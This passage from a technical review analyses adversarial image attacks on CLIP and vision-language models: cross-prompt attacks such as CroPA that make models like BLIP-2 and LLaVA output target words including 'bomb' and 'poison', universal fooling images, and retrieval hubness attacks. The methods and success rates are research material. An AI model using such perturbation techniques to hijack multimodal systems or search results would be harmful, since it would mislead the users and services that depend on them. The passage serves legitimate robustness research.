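Luo and colleagues also concluded that transfer does not depend on the meaning of the target text, but none of the six texts in this comparison names anything visible. The texts were "unknown", "I am sorry", "not sure", "very good", "too late" and "metaphor". "Metaphor" succeeded more than twice as often as "not sure", even though only "not sure" is a sensible reply to a question about a picture. If meaning made no difference, that would count against the concept hypothesis, which predicts that an image that looks like a dog to the model should keep producing answers about dogs. But this comparison could not have revealed an advantage for texts that name visible things.

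*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of targets and found a large effect. The table gives the paper's success rates for images made with a single prompt.

| Target words | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and similar words, such as "dog" and "flower" | 59.8% | 40.3% | 6.1% |
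| Harmful things, such as "bomb" and "poison" | 34.3% | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Emotional words and replies, such as "sorry" and "yes" | 16.9% | 19.2% | 3.0% |

Mittal and colleagues report confirming that CroPA's success doesn't depend on the target's meaning, but they also observe that it does badly on classification and captioning when the target is abstract. With "not sure" as the target, it succeeded on 24% of classification prompts and 0.1% of captioning prompts, compared with 91% and 58% for "metaphor".

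Yang and colleagues explain the advantage of common objects by their frequency in the training data and by the lack of any visual counterpart to emotional words. Their detailed results suggest that common objects also do better because a target succeeds where it is a plausible answer. On BLIP-2, images aimed at "dog" succeeded on 87% of classification prompts, 86% of captioning prompts and 43% of questions. Images aimed at "yes" did best on questions, with success rates of 9%, 4% and 39% respectively. Many of the questions ask about something specific, such as boats or bicycles, and a model that really took the picture for a dog would have no reason to answer "dog" to those. Some of the failures are therefore expected under the concept hypothesis. The same figures would arise, however, if the attack merely made the word "dog" more probable and the language model then used it where it fitted.

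Two examples support that second reading. Yang and colleagues checked which words the model associated with each input position, including those that hold the image. For a picture of a cat attacked with "dog" as the target, the image positions still mostly yielded "cat". They think attacks fail on new prompts because of such traces of the original image. In the other example, the CroPA attack was applied to a picture of a horse with "poison" as the target. The model answered "the horse is eating the poison", which includes the target word but still mentions the horse.

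Yang and colleagues built an attack that pushes the target word into the image and text positions as well as the answer. They report an average success rate of 83.5% on BLIP-2, compared with 67.5% for CroPA and 37.0% for images made with one prompt. Mittal and colleagues could not match these results, obtaining 42% for the target "bomb" where Yang and colleagues report 94%.

Mittal and colleagues tried a different improvement, which uses a picture of the target concept. An image generator draws the target text, and the attack first alters the image so that the model's image encoder gives a similar output for it and for that picture. CroPA then runs from this starting point. On BLIP-2, success across prompts rose from 84% to 93% for "bomb". It rose almost as much, from 85% to 93%, for "too late", a phrase that no picture shows clearly. A better starting point for the optimisation would explain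 both increases, so the result for "bomb" doesn't show that an image with the target's visual properties transfers better.

### The prompt as part of the defence

The wording of CLIP's prompts affects how easily an attack succeeds. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, kept CLIP's weights fixed, varied only the text, and found that both attacks and defences are sensitive to it. They then used adversarial training to learn a better prompt. The learned "word" is a freely adjusted vector that need not correspond to any English word. With a budget of 4/255, adding one such word to the prompts raised accuracy under attack by 8.5% on average compared with hand-written prompts, and accuracy on unaltered images by 13%. In their most effective setting, the gains were 16.7% and 26.4%. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust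 Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, build on this result and say that even a slight change of prompt can influence robustness.

It may seem strange that text can protect an image encoder that has not changed. Let $v$ be the embedding of the original image and $v_\delta$ its embedding after a perturbation $\delta$. CLIP keeps preferring class $a$ to class $b$ under every perturbation within the budget if

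$$v\cdot(t_a-t_b)>\max_{\delta}\,(v-v_\delta)\cdot(t_a-t_b)$$

The left side is the lead of class $a$ before the attack, and the right side is the largest reduction in that lead the attacker can cause. The encoder and the budget fix the set of embeddings $v_\delta$ that an attacker can reach, but both sides also depend on the wording of the prompts through $t_a-t_b$. A good pair of prompts differs along a direction in which natural images of the two classes lie far apart and small perturbations barely move the embedding.

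This makes it harder to measure how well an attack transfers to other wordings. Suppose an attack made with "deer" succeeds on 90% of images, but the same images match a description of a deer only 40% of the time. The perturbation might be specific to the word, or the description might be harder to attack. In the second case, an attack made directly against the description would do little better than 40%.

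A direct comparison between Fort's claim and that of Zhang and colleagues would therefore start with targeted attacks against one set of prompts, under a stated budget. The experimenter would then replace the prompts for every class at once, without changing the images, and record the winning label and the similarity to the target before and after the attack. New attacks against the replacement prompts would show how much success is possible with that wording, and real photographs of the target class would show how well the descriptions work without an attack. Crops would be scored separately, with both the old and the new prompts. Running the whole procedure twice, once with a loss on class probabilities and once with a loss on a single similarity, would test whether the dependence on phrasing comes from CLIP or from the attacker's choice of loss.

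## Could the geometry of the shared space explain the result?

"Deer" and "stag" have similar text embeddings, so an attack aimed at one should transfer to the other to some extent. Transfer supports the concept hypothesis only if it exceeds what this similarity alone would produce. A short calculation gives that amount.

### The transfer that text embeddings predict

CLIP gives captions similar embeddings even when their subjects differ. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between the captions of different photographs, so the raw similarity of two captions overstates what they have in common. Removing the part $m$ that all the prompts share corrects for this, leaving only each class's own part, $u_k$, to compare. If the shared part accounts for all of the 0.51, two captions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have a similarity of only $(0.7-0.51)/(1-0.51)$, or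 about 0.39, once it is removed.

Let $w_k$ be the own part of the prompt the attacker used for class $k$, scaled to length one. Let $w'_k$ be the same thing for a new description of the class, after subtracting whatever all the new descriptions share. The new vector always splits into a piece along the old one and a piece at right angles to it:

$$w'_k=\rho\,w_k+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;r_k$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between $w_k$ and $w'_k$, and $r_k$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $w_k$. $\rho$ should be close to 1 for a synonym and lower for a long, indirect description.

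Suppose an attack has put target class $k$ ahead of a rival class $j$ by the margin $M=v\cdot(w_k-w_j)$, where $v$ is the embedding of the altered image. If $\rho$ is the same for both classes, the margin under the new descriptions is

$$M'=v\cdot(w'_k-w'_j)=\rho M+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\big(v\cdot r_k-v\cdot r_j\big)$$

The first term, $\rho M$, is the transfer that follows from the closeness of the text embeddings. The second term depends on the residual score, $v\cdot r_k$, which is the part of the image's match with the new description that the description's closeness to the attacked prompt does not explain. A real photograph of a deer should have a positive residual score for a good description, because a sentence about antlers describes something in the photograph that the word "deer" partly misses. Under the concept hypothesis, an image of an aeroplane altered to match "deer" should also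 gain a positive residual score. If closeness between texts is the whole explanation, there is no reason to expect the attack to raise this score.

### A worked example

An old margin of 0.1 corresponds to a lead of about 0.07 in raw similarity, because the own part of a typical caption has a length of about $\sqrt{1-0.51}=0.7$. At CLIP's temperature, this lead makes the target about 1,100 times as probable as the rival.

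Suppose the residual directions are random and unrelated to the image. In 512 dimensions, the projection of $v$ on a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The difference between two such projections has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/512}=0.0625$. The new margin therefore averages $0.1\rho$ and has a standard deviation of $0.0625\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The last column of the table is for ten classes, with the target ahead of each of the other nine by 0.1 before the wording changes.

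| $\rho$ | Average new margin | Standard deviation | Average divided by standard deviation | Target beats one rival | Target beats nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 3.3 | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 1.6 | 94% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.9 | 82% | 44% |

If $\rho$ is around 0.9 for synonyms and 0.7 for vague descriptions, synonyms would transfer almost always and vague descriptions clearly less often. Fort saw this pattern with his three sets of labels, and here it arises from an image with no extra resemblance to the target. Even when $\rho$ is 0.5, the target wins 44% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice among ten labels. Transfer at a rate above chance is therefore not evidence for the concept hypothesis.

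The prediction also depends on how long the attack runs. Fort's attacks typically passed a target probability of 90%. If an attack stops exactly there, with the other 10% spread evenly over nine rivals, the raw lead is only 0.044 and $M$ is about 0.063. The average then lies 2.1 standard deviations above zero for $\rho=0.9$ and 1.0 for $\rho=0.7$. Two experimenters using the same photographs and descriptions could therefore report quite different transfer rates if one ran the attack for longer.

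### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that the residual directions are random. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, made a similar calculation for captions with random noise added to their embeddings. To see what real rewording does, they then embedded the ImageNet class names with "a photo of a" in front, swapped that phrase for each of 400 other templates, and recorded how the embeddings moved. On a scale where 0 means that the changes in different dimensions are unrelated and 1 means that they are completely correlated, every model they tested scored close to 1. Rewording therefore moves text embeddings along particular directions rather than evenly in all directions.

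The random part of the margin can be larger than in the example if the residual directions and much of $v$ lie in the same small subspace. Suppose a subspace of 100 dimensions contains all the residual directions and half of the squared length of $v$. Each projection then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/100}=0.071$ instead of 0.044, and transfer becomes less reliable. The random part can also be smaller if the residual directions overlap. "A four legged creature that barks" and a similar sentence about a cat share most of their content, so their residual directions have a common component, which cancels in $v\cdot r_k-v\cdot r_j$.

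Rewording can change the label of an unaltered photograph too. Chowers and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph that CLIP labels a dog when the prompts begin "a photo of a" and a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Part of any failure to transfer therefore comes from this sensitivity to wording rather than from the attack.

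The source class causes a more systematic error. A photograph of an aeroplane has a positive residual score for "vehicle that flies in the air", and an attack that only used the word "airplane" might not remove it. Suppose that before the attack "airplane" leads "deer" by 0.1 under both sets of labels, with $\rho=0.7$. Closeness to the old prompts explains 0.07 of the lead under the new labels, and the residual scores supply the other 0.03. The attack then puts "deer" ahead by 0.1 under the old labels without changing the residual scores. Under the new labels, "deer" leads by $0.07-0.03=0.04$, whereas in a real photograph of a deer it might lead by 0.1. So an altered photograph of an aeroplane could match the description with the antlers, as Fort's did, but its margin could be less than half that of a real deer, and a list of winning labels would not show the difference.

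The two classes may also differ in $\rho$. Suppose the altered image has a projection of 0.2 on $w_{\text{deer}}$ and 0.1 on $w_{\text{airplane}}$. If $\rho$ is 0.6 for the new deer description and 0.9 for the new aeroplane description, closeness predicts a margin of $0.12-0.09=0.03$, whereas using the average $\rho$ of 0.75 for both predicts 0.075. A poor new description of the target can therefore make an attack look more specific to one word than it is.

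Finally, $\rho$ has to come from the text encoder's output. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 new word vectors, which are the inputs to a text encoder, for 40 visual concepts. They found that small changes to any prompt's vectors could make models generate, detect or classify an unrelated subject. One vector was closest to the word "cat", but an image generator drew a vase from it. These changes act mainly in the encoder's last layers, so two prompts can be almost identical at the input and have very different final embeddings.

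Even with these failures, transfer is not enough to infer that an image carries the target concept. The failures make the predicted amount of transfer harder to calculate, but anyone with a copy of CLIP can replace the random directions with measured ones.

### One image for ten paintings

Freiberger and colleagues took transfer much further. They call their fooling images CLIPMasterPrints, a name that recalls synthetic fingerprints made to match many people's real ones. To make one, they chose a list of captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and minimised

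$$L(x)=-\min_k s(x,c_k)$$

so that each step improved the match with whichever caption currently matched worst. They did this in three ways. The first was gradient descent from random noise, with no limit on the pixels. The second was an evolutionary search through the pictures that an image generator's decoder can produce, which works without access to CLIP's weights. The third was projected gradient descent from an ordinary photograph, with a budget of 15/255.

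The first targets were the titles of ten famous paintings, which score about 0.3 with the paintings themselves. A single image made from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, so CLIP ranked it above the *Mona Lisa* for "Mona Lisa" and above *Guernica* for "Guernica". Blurring any part of the image lowered its similarity to every title by 0.1 to 0.2, so it was not a collage with a separate region for each painting.

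They then made fooling images for 25 ImageNet classes and compared them with real photographs. A fooling image beats a photograph if it is more similar than the photograph to the name of the photograph's class. The table gives the share of photographs that a single fooling image beat. The last two columns cover the 25 targeted classes after the embeddings were shifted, as described below.

| How the image was made | Targeted classes (25) | Untargeted classes (975) | Same image, after the shift | New image, made after the shift |
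|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.9% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Search with a generator's decoder | 97.9% | 74.0% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| Projected gradient descent from a photograph | 99.8% | 88.6% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

The second column matters most for the concept hypothesis. An image aimed at 25 randomly chosen classes outscored most real photographs of the other 975 classes, none of which appeared in the attack's captions. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the untargeted names scored well because they were related to the targeted ones. To test this, they took the more specific terms that a dictionary database lists under "dog", targeted half of them, and scored the resulting image against the other half. The untargeted terms scored only slightly lower than the targeted ones, and sometimes just as high. "Vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument" gave similar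 results.

The dog result looks like a stronger version of Fort's, with many related words instead of one synonym. But related words can't fully explain the result for the 975 classes, which include almost everything in ImageNet. Showing that the transfer was specific to dogs would require the left-out breeds to score well above vegetables and vehicles for the same image.

### The middle of the text region

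The figures from Liang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation that involves no concept. If captions have an average similarity of 0.51 to one another, their average embedding has a length of $\sqrt{0.51}$, or about 0.71. An image embedding that pointed in the direction of that average would have a mean similarity of 0.71 to captions in general, more than twice the 0.3 between a photograph and its own caption. The average similarity between an ordinary photograph and a random caption is only 0.15, which follows from the 0.51 between captions, the 0.47 between photographs and the distance of 0.82 between the two centres. An attack therefore needs to move an image only part of the way towards the centre of the captions before it matches nearly every caption better than a real photograph matches its own.

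Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used this to attack image search. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and altered a photograph, within 16/255, so that its embedding pointed towards the average. They added it to a collection of 5,000 photographs and ran 25,000 captions as searches. The altered photograph was the top result for more than 21,000 of them, while no unaltered photograph was the top result for more than 102. Averaging the embeddings of captions about one topic, such as cars, gave an image that came up for searches on that topic. Aiming at an average of text embeddings thus produced wording transfer, since the image matched many descriptions of cars that the attacker never used.

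However, an image in the middle of the text region would not fool a classifier into choosing one particular label, because its similarity to every class is high. The shared part $v\cdot m$ cancelled when Fort compared different captions for the same image, but it counted in full when Freiberger and colleagues compared different images for the same caption.

Shifting the embeddings affects the two comparisons differently, which helps explain the last columns of the table. Let $\Delta$ be the vector from the centre of the text embeddings to the centre of the image embeddings. Following a method from Liang and colleagues, Freiberger and colleagues subtracted $\lambda\Delta$ from every image embedding and added it to every text embedding, with $\lambda=0.25$. This narrows the modality gap. For a fixed caption $t$, the lead of a fooling image $f$ over a real photograph $x$ changes, before any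 rescaling, from $(f-x)\cdot t$ to

$$(f-x)\cdot t+\lambda\,(f-x)\cdot\Delta$$

The photograph lies on the image side of the gap. If the fooling image has moved towards the text side, the second term is negative and the fooling image's lead shrinks. With a gap of 0.82, a fooling image that moved all the way from the image centre to the text centre would lose about 0.17 of its lead. This fits the drop from nearly 100% to between 1% and 3%.

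For a fixed image and two captions, the change is $-\lambda\,\Delta\cdot(t_k-t_j)$. Chowers and colleagues found the gap to be nearly perpendicular to the differences between embeddings of the same kind, so this term is close to zero and the label should rarely change. Consistent with this, when Liang and colleagues tried gaps of different sizes, the best one raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 90.1% to 90.8%. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that such shifts have sometimes lowered performance, but Chowers and colleagues avoided this by first removing the part of the shift that was not perpendicular to the text embeddings. Under their version of the shift, an altered aeroplane that CLIP labels "deer" would keep that label, and so would a real deer.

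The modality gap can account for images that match everything, but it is a poor explanation for Fort's result. CLIPMasterPrints also exploit at least one other weakness, since new images made against the shifted model still score higher than 39% to 63% of the photographs.

### Larger budgets and many targets

A defender of the concept hypothesis can reply that CLIPMasterPrints come from a different kind of attack. No single concept fits both "Guernica" and "Girl with a pearl earring", so an attack on ten titles has to find a compromise between them. An attack on "deer" alone needs no compromise and may find something that deer have in common. Freiberger and colleagues also needed a larger budget, getting poor results at 10/255 and below, while ordinary attacks on CLIP succeed at 1/255. They think their images lie outside the region that natural images occupy in CLIP's space. The image they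 made from a photograph supports this, because its embedding had a similarity of only 0.29 to the photograph's, while pairs of unrelated photographs average 0.47 in the version of CLIP that Liang and colleagues measured.

The reply is right about the number of targets, and it weakens any direct argument from CLIPMasterPrints to Fort's images. But an image can still match many related descriptions, including ones the attacker never used, without carrying one concept.

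The argument about budgets is weaker. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023), each attack had a single target, and even the smallest budget took images well beyond the natural range. The main experiments used ImageBind, which builds on CLIP and adds sound and other kinds of input to the shared space. Zhang, Jha and colleagues paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen class names and altered each photograph to maximise its similarity to the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

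| Image | Average similarity to the text | CLIP-style label matches the text |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with its true class name | 0.29 | 67% |
| Photograph with the target name, before the attack | 0.09 | 0% |
| After an attack at 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| After an attack at 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| After an attack at 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Similarities between photographs and their true names had a standard deviation of 0.05. The average similarity after an attack at 1/255 is more than five standard deviations above that of a natural match, so the attacked images don't have the embeddings of typical photographs of the target.

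At 0.96, the image embedding nearly coincides with the text embedding of the attacked prompt, and wording transfer becomes almost automatic. If $v$ equals the embedding of "a photo of a deer", scoring the image against ten new descriptions is the same as comparing their text embeddings with that of the prompt, so the picture contributes nothing. The old margin would be about 0.7, seven times that of the worked example, so even descriptions with a low $\rho$ would match. Yet the residual score for the target would be close to zero, because $r_k$ is perpendicular to $w_k$ by definition. Transfer can therefore be perfect even when the residual score provides no evidence for the concept hypothesis.

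Fort's attack probably did not go this far, because it gained nothing from the part that all the captions share and usually took fewer than 100 steps. Zhang, Jha and colleagues maximised a single similarity for 7,500 steps. How far a probability attack drifts out of the natural range depends on when it stops. Fort reports probabilities but no similarities, so we can't tell how far his attack drifted.

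A deeper objection is that the text embedding of "deer" is arguably CLIP's best representation of a deer. If an image embedding lands exactly on it, it seems odd to deny that CLIP represents the image as a deer. One answer is that the embeddings of real deer photographs never land there, so CLIP's visual representation of a deer must lie elsewhere, on the other side of the modality gap. Which location matters more depends on what the embedding is used for, and researchers can test that by giving the embedding to other programs.

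### What other programs read from the embedding

Programs that generate a picture or a caption from an image's embedding have to extract more from it than a choice among ten labels. Zhang, Jha and colleagues gave embeddings from the 16/255 attack to an image generator and had a separate classifier label the resulting pictures. The classifier's first choice was the attacker's target for 64% of the pictures, and almost none matched the original photograph's class. For pictures generated from the embeddings of unaltered photographs, the first choice was the photograph's true class only 42% of the time. At this strength, the attack puts enough of the target into the embedding for another program to generate it, and more reliably than the program generates the true class from an unaltered photograph. This is better evidence for the concept hypothesis than a match with a synonym, though it concerns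 only the final embedding.

The result changes for weaker attacks. In another experiment, the attackers could see only the model's outputs and stopped as soon as the label changed. The images' average similarity to the target was 0.26, nearly the same as the 0.29 of a natural pair. These images fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but the generator hardly ever drew the target. When the attackers continued until similarity reached 0.37, the generator drew the target 38% of the time.

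An attacked image can therefore match the target's name about as well as a real photograph does and still lack what the generator needs to draw the target. This is possible because all the embeddings with a similarity of 0.26 to a given text form a large cone around it, and photographs of the target occupy only a small part of that cone. An image can score higher for the target's label than for any other label while its embedding is still clearly different from those of target photographs. Fort's post lacked this comparison with natural images, and the comparison counts against reading his result as a full resemblance to deer.

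Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, examined which part of the cone works best. They drew an axis from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. The positions of unaltered photographs along this axis had a standard deviation of only about 5% of the distance between the two averages in CLIP. Attacks that only maximised similarity to a text drifted out of this band towards the text side. Sawai and Zhou added a term to the attack that kept the embedding on the image side:

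$$\max_{\delta}\;\; v_\delta\cdot t+\lambda\,(t-v_\delta)\cdot\hat g$$

Here $v_\delta$ is the embedding of the altered image, $t$ is the embedding of the target text, and $\hat g$ is the unit vector pointing from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. $\lambda$ was set so that the altered images had the same average position along $\hat g$ as unaltered ones.

With a budget of 32/255, both versions of the attack changed CLIP's label to the target every time, but they had different effects on programs that write captions from CLIP embeddings. Sawai and Zhou counted a success when the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, whose names best matched the caption. Adding the extra term raised the success rate from 44.0% to 57.4% for one captioning program and from 55.7% to 64.9% for another. Controlling the position along a random direction instead lowered the rates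 to 37.1% and 48.6%. These figures take each attack at its best stopping point, so the similarities may differ slightly between attacks. On ImageBind, they compared the attacks at equal similarity. At a similarity of 0.5, an image generator drew the target in 69% of cases without the term and 82% with it, by a similar top-ten standard.

These results qualify the idea that adversarial images work because they leave the region of natural photographs. An attack that maximises a single similarity moves the image out of that region along the modality gap, but this movement is not needed to change the label, and it makes the captions worse. Even a captioning program trained only on text embeddings did better with images kept on the image side (72.0%) than with images pushed to the text side (57.4%). Movement along the gap is therefore a side effect of some attacks and does not explain why the target's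 name matches.

But an embedding can have an ordinary position on this one axis and be unusual in every other respect. Sawai and Zhou compared the ImageBind embeddings of images before and after simple changes. An unattacked photograph and its mirror image had an average similarity of 0.97. For attacked images at a target similarity of 0.7, the figure was 0.44 with the extra term and 0.40 without it. With blurring, the figures were 0.30 and 0.19, compared with 0.91 for unattacked photographs. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used this instability as a defence. They passed attacked images through a generative model that redraws its input, and the attacks' success fell to nearly zero. Ordinary JPEG compression had already cut the success of the attacks by Zhang, Jha and colleagues on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, so the success of this defence is not enough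 to show that redrawing returns the image to the natural region. Any process that disturbs fine detail may weaken the attacks, even if real photographs of the target also contain that detail.

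## Are the perturbations real but fragile features of the target class?

The fine detail that JPEG compression removes could carry real information about the target class in the form of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed these faint but predictive patterns and tested the idea on ordinary image classifiers.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Take two classes, with $y=1$ for deer and $y=-1$ for aeroplanes, and scale the feature $h$ to have an average of zero and a variance of one over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to be high for deer and low for aeroplanes:

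$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,h(x)\big]\ge\kappa\quad\text{for some }\kappa>0$$

It is robustly useful if the same holds when an attacker makes the worst possible change $\delta$ to every image, within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is below zero. A high value of the feature then indicates a deer in natural images but an aeroplane in attacked ones.

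An invented example shows how a single pattern can be both informative and fragile. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that photographs of deer are 0.5 levels brighter than average at half of these values and 0.5 levels darker at the rest, and that photographs of aeroplanes have the opposite pattern. Suppose also that each value varies independently with a standard deviation of 25 levels. The pattern would be too faint to see. But a network could add up each value's difference from average, flipping the sign where deer are darker. The pattern would then contribute 1,536 levels to the total for a deer and −1,536 for an aeroplane, while the random variation would have a standard deviation of only $25\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1,386. The sign of the total would give the correct class 87% of the time. An attacker who changes every value by one level can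 shift the average total for a deer from 1,536 to −1,536, and do the reverse for an aeroplane, which cuts the accuracy to 13%.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether attacks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on nothing but attacked images.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, and another on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.
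2. They chose a target class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to make the classifier assign the image to that class.
3. They replaced the image's true label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

This experiment limited the size of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each value. For CIFAR-10, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could not exceed 0.5, which allows about 2.3 levels per value if the attack spreads the change evenly.

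In the random version of the training set, each image received a random target class. In the shifted version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every training image labeled "deer" was a picture of a cat. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
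| Attacked images, random version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. All the labels in the shifted version look wrong to a person, and a network that learned from the visible content would label real cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of deer. It scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

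The random version is weaker evidence, because an attack can also strengthen robust features slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by only 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's link to the label, and the attack then creates a link of 0.1, which a network can learn. In the shifted version, the link starts at −1 and the attack only weakens it to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the random version but only 6.8%, below chance, on the shifted one.

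In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made the attacked images with an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on fragile patterns. The network trained on the shifted version of these images scored only 5.8% and gave 65.5% of the unaltered photographs the label of the next class, so it had learned from the visible content. Relabelling alone therefore doesn't produce the effect, and the attacked classifier must also use fragile patterns.

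Eric Wallace, commenting on the paper, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one by learning from its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the new network acquires the old one's features, but see this as support for their view. For example, a classifier might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background. A second network trained on such labels would associate green with frogs, and would recognise real frogs better than chance because photographs of frogs are often green. If the old network's features did not work on natural photographs, the new network would not work on them either.

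Later theory suggests that the effect is fairly general. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved for a simple type of network that perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them, whatever the distribution of the data. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* extends this kind of result to perturbations of a few pixels, under stricter assumptions about the data. If the proofs carry over to deep networks, relabelling should succeed whenever an attack follows the gradients of a good classifier. That success would show that the perturbation carries what the classifier learned about the class, but not how the classifier stores it, so interference would remain possible.

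### Why a fragile pattern could fit every description

A non-robust feature is both broad and brittle, although Fort contrasted a "broad concept" with a "brittle quirk". For example, if photographers usually photograph deer with long lenses, those pictures might share a faint grain that pictures of aeroplanes lack.

CLIP's training would connect such a grain with deer in general rather than with one phrase. Consider a photograph $i$ with the embedding $v_i$ and a caption with the embedding $t_i$. During training, as in a targeted attack, the loss falls fastest when $v_i$ moves in the direction $t_i-\sum_j p_{ij}t_j$, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that CLIP gives caption $j$. The average of this direction over all the photographs with the grain is

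$$q=\mathbb{E}\Big[t_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,t_j\;\Big|\;\text{grain present}\Big]$$

Training therefore encourages the image encoder to shift an embedding roughly along $q$ whenever the grain appears. If an attack adds the grain to a picture of an aeroplane and shifts its embedding by $\beta q$, the picture's match with any description $t'$ rises by about $\beta\,q\cdot t'$. This estimate leaves out the scaling of embeddings to length one and assumes that the grain has the same effect in every picture. But it explains how wording transfer could arise, because the captions behind $q$ might include both "a stag at dawn" and "two deer by the road", so $q$ is not specific to one wording.

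The average would also reflect the forests and antlers that many captions mention, so a fragile grain could raise the residual score of "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Even a positive residual score therefore could not show whether the perturbation resembles a deer in any way a person would recognise.

Whether an aeroplane with the grain "looks like the broad concept" of a deer to CLIP then depends partly on what "concept" means. The grain is part of the concept if a concept is whatever the model uses to recognise the class across many captions and photographs. But if a concept has to include some of what makes an animal a deer, the grain is only a clue that happens to accompany deer. Fort's phrase "to the classifier" fits the first, broader meaning.

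The patterns may also be partly meaningful to people. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), each perturbation contains only fragments of recognisable features, and noise hides them. When the researchers assembled the fragments, recognisable features emerged, some of which added properties of a different class to the original image.

### Attacks that carry no features of the target

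Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without such features. He trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design as the one he attacked but different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

$$L\big(f_0,x',\text{target}\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i,x',\text{true class}\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the network under attack, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are the others and $x'$ is the altered image. The first term pushes $f_0$ towards the target, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the true class. If real photographs of the target share a pattern that all eleven networks have learned, adding it would lower the first term but raise the second. The attack therefore has to find weaknesses peculiar to $f_0$.

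With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). But a newly trained network classified only 0.8% of the altered images as the same target, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted version of the relabelling experiment. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10. A network should give unaltered photographs their true class if it learned from the perturbations, and the next class in the list if it learned from the visible content.

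| How the training images were made | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on an ordinary classifier | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on an adversarially trained classifier | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, attack that spares the other networks | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about the target from the images made with his special attack. Its score of 2.5% is well below chance, possibly in part because the second term of the loss added patterns of the true class, which carries the wrong label in this experiment.

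His ordinary attack also gave a weaker result than Ilyas and colleagues had found, and the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. He had used a different network, a different kind of limit on the perturbation, and ten steps instead of 100. When he limited the size of the whole perturbation, as they had, the figures were 33.2% for the true class and 27.3% for the next class. The balance between fragile and visible features therefore depends on the attack and the network.

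Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. A network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the training images. A simple linear rule solves the task and withstands very large perturbations. But when a large network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, reversed almost all its answers.

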